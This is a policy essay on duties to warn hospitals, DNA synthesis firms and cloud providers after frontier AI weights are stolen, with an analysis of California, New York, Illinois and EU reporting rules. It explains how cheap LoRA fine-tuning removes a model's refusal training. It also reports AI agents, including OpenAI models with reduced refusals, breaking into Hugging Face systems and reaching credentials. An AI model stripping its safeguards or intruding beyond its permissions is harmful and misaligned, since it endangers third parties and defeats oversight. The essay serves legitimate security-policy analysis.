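# Whether downstream defenders must be told when dangerous AI model weights have been stolen

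## What stolen weights give a thief, and who could defend against them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in successive layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Everything the model can do, from drafting a letter to finding a flaw in a web server, results from that arithmetic. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research institute RAND described weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, and urged developers to start investing immediately in protecting them, in case those capabilities grew quickly.

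If someone copies the weights of a model that can give real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the developer can repair its own security afterwards, but any attacks will fall on hospitals, power companies and software firms. Most of the people who could stop those attacks don't work for the developer. People disagree about whether anyone must warn these downstream defenders, and how soon, because a warning can also compromise a confidential investigation or reveal a national-security secret.

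### Why a copy escapes the developer's control

Most customers use a leading model by sending text to the developer's servers, which run the model and return an answer. The developer can log these exchanges, block requests for dangerous help, such as with a toxin, and close the account of anyone who keeps asking. These safeguards are separate from the model and run on computers the developer controls. A thief who has the weights can run the model elsewhere without them, and the developer has no way to recall the copy.

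A large model's weights can fit on a portable drive. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta published in 2023, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes. The strongest models of 2026 need more space, and running one at a useful speed takes a lot of specialised hardware.

One safeguard remains in stolen weights, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights themselves. But more training can undo that change. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to AI, collects experiments that show this. Qi and colleagues weakened a model's refusals by training it further on a handful of hostile examples, and found that even harmless data weakened them somewhat. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

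The price is low because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a table of weights W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin tables, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), instead of retraining all d × k numbers. The altered model then uses W + BA. If d and k are both 8,192 and r is 8, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 67 million, or about 0.2 per cent as many.

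The $200 figure is for a 2023 model and would not hold for a much larger one. The method probably carries over, though, and a thief who can run a frontier model already has the right kind of hardware. Closed models can also lose their safeguards. Zhan and colleagues stripped protections from one through the developer's own fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt a model without seeing its weights. A developer can shut down such a service, but whoever obtains the weights can remove the safeguards and pass the result on to others, as *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out, so one theft may end with many holders.

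### Stolen accounts, copied outputs and open release

Criminals already steal access to AI models in quantity, which is different from stealing the models themselves. In "LLMjacking", they take a company's login credentials for a hosted model and resell the use of it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators at Google's security firm Mandiant found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations before access was revoked. Cancelling the credentials stops the use. The same remedy exists for unauthorised access to a hosted model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but there is no equivalent for a copied file of model weights.

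A rival can also train its own model to imitate another's answers, a technique known as distillation. US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Just Security notes that it is hard to measure from outside how much ability the imitator gains. A thief who copies the weights gets all of the original model's ability.

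CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a worry about models whose developers publish the weights, and it applies to stolen models too. Governments can still tolerate open release while treating a theft as an emergency. The US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it was considering models that developers had chosen to publish, with the abilities models had at the time. A developer that publishes can test the model first and hold it back if it is dangerous. Defenders can download the published file on the same day as everyone else and find out what it does, whereas after a theft they have nothing to examine. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by more than 100 experts, that stolen weights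 bring the risks of open weights, potentially without any of the mitigations.

### The known thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. The closest case since then was at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers.

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that intruders had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Its first bulletin, three days later, mentioned access to secret keys but no sign of leaked model data, according to a Chinese trade-press summary, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). A second intrusion followed on 23 and 24 October, through an outside cloud provider. On 9 November the company revised its account to say that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers, as Claims Journal's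 *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports; 杨 specifies unfinished model weights. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, heard of the incident on 2 November and learned four days later that intruders might have reached customer data, Greig writes.

Outsiders have accessed model weights, but these came from half-trained models belonging to a hosting firm's customers, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they could help with an attack. By early December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly confirmed losing the weights of its own model. This is weak evidence that none has, because the public would not know about a theft that nobody detected or that the victim agreed to keep quiet about.

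### Models that outsiders do not know exist

Defenders can learn much about a public model by using it and reading the developer's safety documents. The most valuable model to steal may be one they can't study in these ways, such as an unreleased one. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Based on more than two dozen sources, her article also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

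Her sources are anonymous, but the companies' own statements support her account. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff use heavily for coding, AI agent work and generating data, and that it has no plans to release. It was noticeably better than earlier models, though the improvement was smaller than the previous one. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that the company would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. If someone stole one of either company's internal models, a hospital's security team would still be preparing for the public models it knew about.

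Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, has been in roughly this position, although without a theft. In July 2026 it found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger pre-release model, had broken in during an internal test with their refusals on cyber tasks reduced. Hugging Face had detected and analysed the attack, largely with its own AI tools, before anyone publicly named the models. But the intruder had already reached data by the time Hugging Face caught it, and OpenAI had to reveal that an unreleased model was involved.

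### What each defender could do with a warning

The minimum useful warning is something like "a model with strong cyber and biology abilities was probably copied around a certain date." Defenders can start much of their work, but not all of it, with only that information.

| Defender | Possible action | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Network defenders, such as security staff at hospitals, banks and utilities | Install security fixes faster, isolate critical systems, watch for intruders more closely | The fact of theft and the kind of ability; the model's typical methods would help a search of the logs |
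| Software makers | Look for flaws in their products and fix them early | The fact of theft to begin; results from the model itself to know where to look |
| DNA synthesis firms, which make DNA to order | Check customers and orders more strictly, go back over recent orders | The fact of theft and the kind of ability; the biological tasks the model does well, to adjust the screening |
| Health agencies | Step up surveillance for unusual illness, check stocks of tests and drugs | The fact of theft and the kind of ability; the likely pathogens, to choose tests and drugs |
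| Cloud providers and model-hosting sites | Look for the model on their machines, refuse to host copies | Technical details of the model |
| The public | Install updates, take more care with suspicious messages | The fact of theft |

Cloud providers need the most detail, because knowing that a model has been stolen doesn't help them recognise it. A hash, a short code computed from the file, can identify an exact copy, but altering a single weight changes the hash, so it no longer matches once a thief has removed the model's safeguards. More durable clues include the number and size of the model's layers, the memory it needs, and its characteristic answers to a set of test questions. Even with these, a provider may be unable to see inside a customer's encrypted workload. A government that stole the weights could also run them in its own data centre, so searching cloud services is most useful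 against thieves who have to rent computers.

Software makers are in a better position than the table suggests, because the model's developer still has a copy after the theft. The developer can use it to find the sort of flaws the thief would find in widely used programs, and report them to the firms that can fix them, without mentioning the theft. This provides part of the benefit of a warning, but a software maker that doesn't know why the fixes are urgent may well put them in its ordinary queue.

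In biology, the details that would help defenders are dangerous to share. DNA synthesis firms compare customers' orders with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If the stolen model is good at redesigning a harmful sequence so it no longer resembles the original, the firms would want to know which sequences it can redesign and what sort of changes it makes. A hostile reader would also learn what to try from a warning that included those details. The firms could tighten their checks on customers without this information.

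Acting on news of a theft without further details also has drawbacks. Hospitals cannot keep systems disconnected for months, and a security team that hears only that a strong model has been stolen must guess which of several hundred overdue fixes to install first. Still, the more than 20 specialists from industry, government and elsewhere whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat information and incidents second in importance among AI security priorities, behind only a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Several of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, so the ranking warrants some caution. The authors have in mind sharing between AI labs, industry and government, which would not obviously include a small DNA synthesis firm.

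### Day 0

On day 0 of a hypothetical case, a developer finds signs, but not proof, that someone has copied an unreleased model with strong cyber and biology abilities. The developer calls the FBI, which opens an investigation and asks the developer to stay silent.

The developer could now send three kinds of message. A report is a confidential account of the theft to a government body. A warning goes to downstream defenders to help them prepare, and may be public or private. A public announcement reaches everyone, including the thief and other potential attackers. A developer can file a report without warning anyone, and can warn a few hundred security teams without announcing the theft publicly.

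By the evening of day 0, the developer has in effect made its report. The DNA synthesis firms, the hospitals and the cloud providers have heard nothing and have no reason to suspect that the model exists.

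## What AI laws require after a weight theft, and who receives the report

The developer called the FBI on day 0, which was more than any US AI law would have required. Three states have passed laws on safety incidents at frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, but none covers a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The European Union has a voluntary code that does cover such a theft. A developer that has signed the code has five days to report the theft to a government office, where officials can then decide whether to tell anyone else.

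### Three state laws that wait for an injury

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, released or not, so it would probably cover the unreleased model in the day 0 case. Developers must report any "critical safety incident". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI legislation, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other reportable incidents are a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm caused by a "catastrophic risk", and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

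A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. Criminals who directed a stolen model through a series of bank thefts would probably not cause a reportable incident, however much they took, as long as nobody was hurt.

The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident until somebody has been injured, so neither deadline applies before then, even though the shorter one seems designed for thefts that threaten lives.

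Suppose the thieves use the model against a hospital on day 40 and a patient dies. If the developer learns the same day that its model was involved, it has until day 55 to report, or until day 41 if more deaths look imminent. But it may well never find out, because it can't see what a stolen copy is doing. The hospital's security staff might find traces of an AI-run attack in their logs, but they wouldn't know that a model had been stolen.

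The legislators who passed SB 53 wrote that they wanted authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but a rule that requires a report only after an injury serves that aim poorly. A narrow rule has some merit, because minor reports can overwhelm a state office. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". One of the office's deputy directors had testified in August 2026 that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger law.

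New York and Illinois copied California's definition and shortened the deadline. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the same deadline, with reports going to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both laws keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Reasonable belief is easier to meet than California's "discovering" test, but the developer must still believe that someone has been hurt.

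Neither law is in operation yet. The final RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Incident reporting in Illinois begins the same day, according to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

All three states exempt reports of a "critical safety incident" from their public-records laws. A developer that voluntarily reported a theft that had hurt nobody couldn't be sure its report would be exempt, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to advise against reporting it.

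A developer can still voluntarily take on a duty to warn. Each state requires the largest developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. No state requires a developer to promise in its framework that it will alert hospitals after a theft, but a developer that made this promise would have to keep it. In New York and Illinois, breaking it could cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

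### The definition New York gave up

New York's legislature had passed a broader rule in 2025. The law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, quotes a definition of "safety incident" that included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. A theft counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if it hadn't hurt anyone. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate defined critical harm as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had almost the same wording.

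The theft of a model with strong cyber and biology abilities would very likely have met that test. How soon the developer had to act would have depended on the strength of its evidence, though under the earlier print of the bill, the reporting period began once the developer reasonably believed a theft had occurred. The developer would then have had 72 hours to inform the state attorney general and homeland security officials, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

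The governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). In March 2026 she signed an amendment that repealed this text and replaced it with the current one, which uses California's definition. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* had presented the 72-hour deadline as an improvement on California's 15 days. For a theft, the change of definition matters far more, because the deadline applies only if the theft meets the definition.

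Even the version of the law that New York gave up would have sent the report to state officials. The government would have learned of the theft weeks or months earlier, but hospitals would still have depended on what it did next.

### Europe's five days

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its Article 55, as quoted in the law firm act legal's note *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities as appropriate. The Act defines a serious incident by its results and does not list weight theft among them. The listed results are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement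 of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

The second layer is the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Those who don't sign must show it in some other way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on the most powerful models, gives signatories five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights" (Measure 9.3). The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets of a model" from secure storage, by the model itself or by "an unauthorised actor". Signatories must report such a breach even if it hurts nobody. On this wording, they would also have to report an intruder who reached the weights but may not have copied them.

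The initial report must describe what happened, what the developer is doing about it, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. A developer could use the report to recommend that synthesis firms or hospitals be told, but the AI Office could ignore the recommendation.

The Code doesn't settle how its deadlines apply in the day 0 case. It sets the same deadline for developers who "suspect with reasonable likelihood" a causal link between the model and the breach. That wording seems to have been written for a model that breaks into something, not a model that is stolen. A regulator would probably still read it broadly enough to cover a developer that has signs of a theft but no proof, because signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. The deadlines also apply "save in exceptional circumstances", and a developer might well argue that an FBI request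 for silence qualifies.

The Code's glossary gives the AI Act's definitions priority over its own, and the Act defines "serious incident" by harm. A developer could therefore argue that a theft nobody has yet exploited is not a serious incident, whatever Measure 9.3 adds. It could also point out that the Act regulates models on the EU market and that the stolen model was never put on any market. However, the Code applies to a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release, and naming exfiltration would have little point if the Code didn't cover it until someone was hurt.

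Developers and regulators have run into this uncertainty with incidents other than theft. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face break-in but filed no formal report on the later "RubyGems" incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed for Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, so clearer answers may follow.

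Article 78 of the Act governs what officials may do with a report once they receive it. They must protect trade secrets, investigations and national security interests. The article doesn't affect any rights and duties authorities have to exchange information and issue warnings, and it lets the Commission and member states share confidential material with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement. So European officials could warn hospitals about a stolen model without breaching Article 78, but the article doesn't require them to.

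### The US cyber reporting law and the 2026 accords

The closest thing to a duty to warn in US federal law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022 without AI in mind. It requires companies in critical sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. This duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. The draft covered most companies above small-business size in the listed sectors, which include information technology, so a large AI developer would probably be included. The theft of its model weights would be a serious loss of confidentiality even if no one was hurt.

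CIRCIA also requires CISA to check any report of an ongoing threat immediately for "cyber threat indicators" that it can anonymize and share with suitable recipients, along with defensive measures. Indicators are usually technical details such as the internet addresses an attacker uses. But the legal definition also includes descriptions of information that intruders have taken, so it could stretch to a description such as "the weights of a model with strong cyber abilities". Anonymizing that would be difficult because only a handful of companies could have lost such a model. CISA also has discretion over who counts as a suitable recipient, and a small synthesis firm would not obviously qualify.

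The two international and industry agreements of autumn 2026 are voluntary. President Trump and AI companies signed one of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the accord's first deadlines are for six companies to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. An auditor might learn of a theft through this work, but none of these steps involves alerting anyone who would face the resulting attacks.

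The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the call has no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Still, two leading developers have publicly committed to tell somebody about serious incidents, while the state laws do not require them to report a theft that has hurt no one.

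### Day 0 under each rule

The table applies the binding rules and the EU Code to the day 0 case, with no victim so far.

| Rule | Must the developer report on these facts? | Deadline where the rule applies | Who receives the report | Whom officials may tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, any suitable authority | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
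| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | No | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, any suitable authority | Other government bodies |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | No | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; for imminent danger, any suitable authority | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
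| AI Act, Article 55 | Doubtful | "Without undue delay" | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | Other EU authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement; others through a warning |
| EU Code, Measure 9.3 (signatories only) | Probably, once suspicion is reasonable | 5 days | AI Office; national authorities as applicable | As under Article 55 |
| CIRCIA (once a final rule is in effect) | Probably, once belief is reasonable | 72 hours | CISA | Federal agencies; suitable outsiders, in anonymous form |

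The FBI's request for silence does not conflict with any state AI law, because none requires the developer to disclose the theft. A developer that has signed the EU Code, however, may have to decide by day 5 whether to honor the request or report the theft confidentially to the EU's AI Office.

### What a defender could demand

None of these AI rules gives a private defender, such as a hospital, a synthesis firm or a cloud provider, the right to learn of the theft. Public bodies are in a somewhat better position. California's officials could send an incident report to a state health department because it is a government agency, and a developer facing imminent danger might choose the department as the suitable authority to inform, but both routes are discretionary. Officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity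 and national security before they pass on a report. They have no matching instruction to consider the risk to people who aren't warned.

The state laws don't provide for officials to warn a hospital, but they don't forbid officials to do so in their own words without handing over the report. The public will get an anonymous, aggregated annual summary, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summary can't include anything that would compromise public safety or national security.

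An Illinois law will protect employees who work on these risks if they tell the state, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to public health. The provision doesn't list hospitals or security teams at other companies, so an employee who contacted one directly would have to look for protection in other law.

General cybersecurity law in Europe goes further than the AI rules. Under the NIS2 directive, when a significant cyber threat may affect a company's customers, the company must tell those customers what they can do about it. A national authority may also inform the public of a significant incident, or order the company to do so, when public awareness is needed. The directive covers cloud providers, and it might cover an AI company that sells access to its models online, depending on how regulators classify it. But the duty to tell customers doesn't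 extend to a hospital that buys nothing from the developer, and the authority doesn't have to inform the public.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, argue that states should make model theft reportable even when it has caused no harm. If developers report only mass harm, they write, the government learns little that it wouldn't already know. This argument is good for disasters but weaker for single deaths, since a state might know that a hospital patient had died in a cyberattack but not that a stolen model was behind it. Their proposal still makes sense for theft, because a report is most useful before anybody dies. They also suggest that where quick reporting would interfere with containing an incident, the law could require a bare notice first and the details later. That would suit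 a developer that has almost no details on day 0.

Arnold and Llerena also worry about reports sitting unread in a state agency with little power to act. Large developers must send California confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months, and New York and Illinois will require the same. A summary might already outline what the stolen model can do. New York's officials will be free to pass the summaries to other government bodies, but the California and Illinois laws mention no such power. Arnold and Llerena call such restrictions confusing, because the federal government would have to lead on any serious threat to national security.

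They propose that governments "should be empowered to disseminate information to the public and to vulnerable companies", where appropriate. They accept that details can be dangerous to publish and that companies have secrets to protect. Their proposal would allow officials to warn people but not require it, so officials could still decide that an investigation or a secret mattered more. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI systems break out of their controls, and that governments are demanding change. If governments get the reports they want, an official will decide whether to warn a hospital, instead of the company, but the hospital still won't have a right to be told about the theft.

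## The case for warning defenders promptly

Most of those who want defenders told about AI dangers have written about neighbouring problems, such as a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model, or an AI system that breaks out of a test. Applied to stolen weights, their claims add up to this argument:

1. If someone misuses a stolen model, most of the victims will be outside the company that lost it.
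2. Most of the people who could prevent or limit the harm are outside it too.
3. Some of their defences take weeks or months, so a delay uses up time that nobody can recover.
4. The thief already knows about the theft, so secrecy mainly keeps defenders ignorant.
5. Whoever creates a danger owes a warning to the people exposed to it.

So somebody must warn the defenders promptly, and the obvious candidate is the developer.

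The points about victims, defenders and time show only that a warning would be useful. If secrecy achieves little, a warning also has little downside. The argument still needs its last premise to show that warning defenders is a duty rather than a favour.

### Victims and defenders outside the company

Few people would dispute that outsiders bear most of the harm from stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves don't face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to deploy models safely. The developer also loses money, since a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, but that loss is more a reason to pursue the thief, and perhaps to keep the theft quiet, than to warn defenders such as hospitals.

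*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) draws on interviews with 66 experts to propose a way of sharing news of dangerous AI abilities. It lists AI companies among the possible defenders, but most of the work would fall to others, such as government agencies, cloud providers and DNA synthesis firms.

Even some people who doubt that AI calls for drastic measures support prompt warnings. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against restricting what AI companies can release. They would rather make society more resilient, and they want government to "rapidly disseminate information" to downstream actors so they can improve their defences. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. This helps the case for warning them but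 also complicates it, because a school with no security staff can't do much with a warning.

### What a day, a month or a year allows

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the best version of the argument from lead time in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, although she wasn't writing about theft. She observes that the cost of matching an AI ability falls quickly after someone first achieves it. Until it falls, defenders have what she calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which they know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. A theft gives one attacker the ability before that period ends, and defenders who aren't told will keep planning as if they still had time.

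The longer the buffer would have lasted, the more time a theft takes from defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, a theft brings the danger forward by only a few months, and a warning can't save more time than that. An unreleased model like the one in the day 0 case is probably further ahead of publicly available models, so its theft would take more time from defenders.

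Suppose defenders hear of the theft on day w, a defence takes D days, and the first attack comes on day a. The defence is ready in time if w + D ≤ a. If the attack comes on day 45, a warning on day 2 leaves 43 days to prepare, while a warning on day 30 leaves only 15. Defences that take longer can still help against later attacks.

The thief also needs time to get a stolen model running. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* estimates, very roughly, that running a model with 8 trillion weights takes about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and $10,000 a day. A rich criminal group could afford $300,000 a month, but it would still have to get the machines and build the software that a leading model needs to work well, which might take days or weeks. A state with its own data centre might need much less time.

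Toner lists many possible defences but doesn't say how long they take. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds others, including tools for patching critical infrastructure quickly and sequencing wastewater to detect genetic fragments that are spreading exponentially. The table sorts some of these defences, and others from the day 0 case, by rough estimates of how long each takes.

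| Time needed | Against cyberattacks | Against biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| About a day | Install available fixes on the most exposed machines; shut off unnecessary remote access; put extra staff on the logs | Hold orders from new customers for a manual check |
| About a month | Clear much of the backlog of fixes; find and repair flaws in common software with the developer's copy of the model | Go back over past orders; start exchanging data on suspicious customers between synthesis firms |
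| A year or more | Rebuild hospital and utility networks so that one break-in can't spread; retrain staff | Stockpile protective equipment; extend disease monitoring; develop broad-spectrum vaccines and drugs |

Delaying a warning by two weeks makes little difference to a defensive project that takes a year. Such projects should start before any theft, because other attackers will soon have the same abilities. Toner thinks work on some of the biological defences should already have begun. For defences that take a day, the delay does harm only if the attack comes before the warning. An early warning can even waste some of these quick defences, since a hospital can't keep extra staff checking its logs for months.

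The premise matters most for defences that take about a month, because a two-week delay uses up half that time. Repairing common software is probably the most valuable of these. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls it sensible to give the largest software vendors early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos so that they can patch first, because language models work best on software like the widely used programs in their training data. A stolen model would have the same strengths, so the makers of major browsers and operating systems should be among the first to be told of a theft.

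A month may be too short for synthesis firms. A customer can split a dangerous DNA sequence into fragments and order them from different companies, so a firm that tightens only its own checks may not detect this. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that the White House's 2025 plan calls on the US government to bring the firms together and set up a way to share data on possibly malicious customers. If the firms have to negotiate a data-sharing system after a theft, that could easily take longer than a month.

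Defenders would also lose time working out what to do. Gekker and colleagues note that existing incident response plans largely leave out model theft, and they recommend exercises that simulate it. A rehearsal could save a hospital as many days as an earlier warning. Developers could also help beforehand. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models, asks developers to publish policies on how they will disclose dangerous capabilities, including those of models they keep private. Defenders who already knew roughly what an internal model could do could be warned of its theft in a single sentence.

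### What the thief already knows

The premise about secrecy is the weakest of the five as it stands. Thieves know they took the weights, but they may not know the developer has noticed. While they feel safe, they may leave the copy on rented machines that police could seize, or stay inside the developer's network where investigators can watch them. Once they learn that the developer knows, they could move the copy, sell it, publish it or attack sooner.

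Warning defenders can be worthwhile even if it hurries the attack. Suppose the thieves plan to attack on day 60, but news of a warning on day 5 makes them attack on day 20 instead. The defenders still get 15 days to prepare, whereas with silence they would have had none before the attack on day 60. Silence is better only if it gives investigators a real chance of recovering every copy, or of stopping the thieves in some other way, before day 60. That chance is higher if the thief is an employee who walked out with a drive last night than if it is a foreign intelligence service.

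A thief who copied an unreleased model might need weeks to find out that it is good at biology, but a detailed warning would reveal this. METR concedes that transparency sometimes trades off against security. The developer could leave the details out of a widely shared warning and give them only to the few defenders who need them.

According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the success of coordinated disclosure depends on attackers either not knowing that an ability is available or not being able to get a model that has it. Neither condition holds for a thief who has tested the stolen model, though both may still hold for other attackers. A public announcement would tell those attackers about the ability without giving them the weights, so they would still lack the model until the thief sold or published a copy. But the announcement might also prompt buyers to look for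 the thief.

A narrower premise is easier to defend, namely that secrecy protects little once the thieves know they have been detected, or once nobody has a realistic chance of recovering the stolen copy. Many thefts by states would probably meet at least one of these conditions.

US agencies have already warned publicly about distillation, which uses a model's answers to imitate it. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory naming the six Chinese firms they accuse and recommending countermeasures. Anyone may share the advisory and the accused firms can read it, so the agencies must have decided that the benefits of telling everyone outweighed the harm of showing the firms what they knew. The precedent is limited because distillation doesn't involve stealing weights, and the main victims were AI companies. The warning also wasn't prompt, since the agencies date the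 campaigns to at least late 2024.

### Who owes the warning

New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, comes close to the last premise. He compares AI to a car without seatbelts and says his bill, the original RAISE Act, calls for the sort of safeguard "we'd expect of any company working on a potentially dangerous product". Gounardes evidently believes that building something dangerous brings obligations, but his bill would have required companies to report a stolen model to state officials, not to the people in danger.

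A developer that keeps dangerous weights should warn defenders when they are stolen, even if it could object that the thief created the danger. Someone who keeps a tiger should likewise tell the neighbours when it gets out, even if a burglar opened the cage. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar objection to restrictions on releasing models, saying that they fall on companies that build tools and not on the criminals who misuse them. The objection has less force against a duty to warn, because a warning burdens a developer far less than withholding a product.

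The argument could instead rest on the principle that anyone who knows of a serious danger, and can warn the people exposed to it without much difficulty or harm, should do so. There would then be no need to settle who created the danger, and the duty would cover a developer that had done nothing wrong. It would also cover a government that learned of the theft from the developer, which the original premise doesn't. The drawback is that a warning may do considerable harm if it ruins an investigation, so the new principle depends more on the weak premise about secrecy. This leaves open whether a court would recognise either principle.

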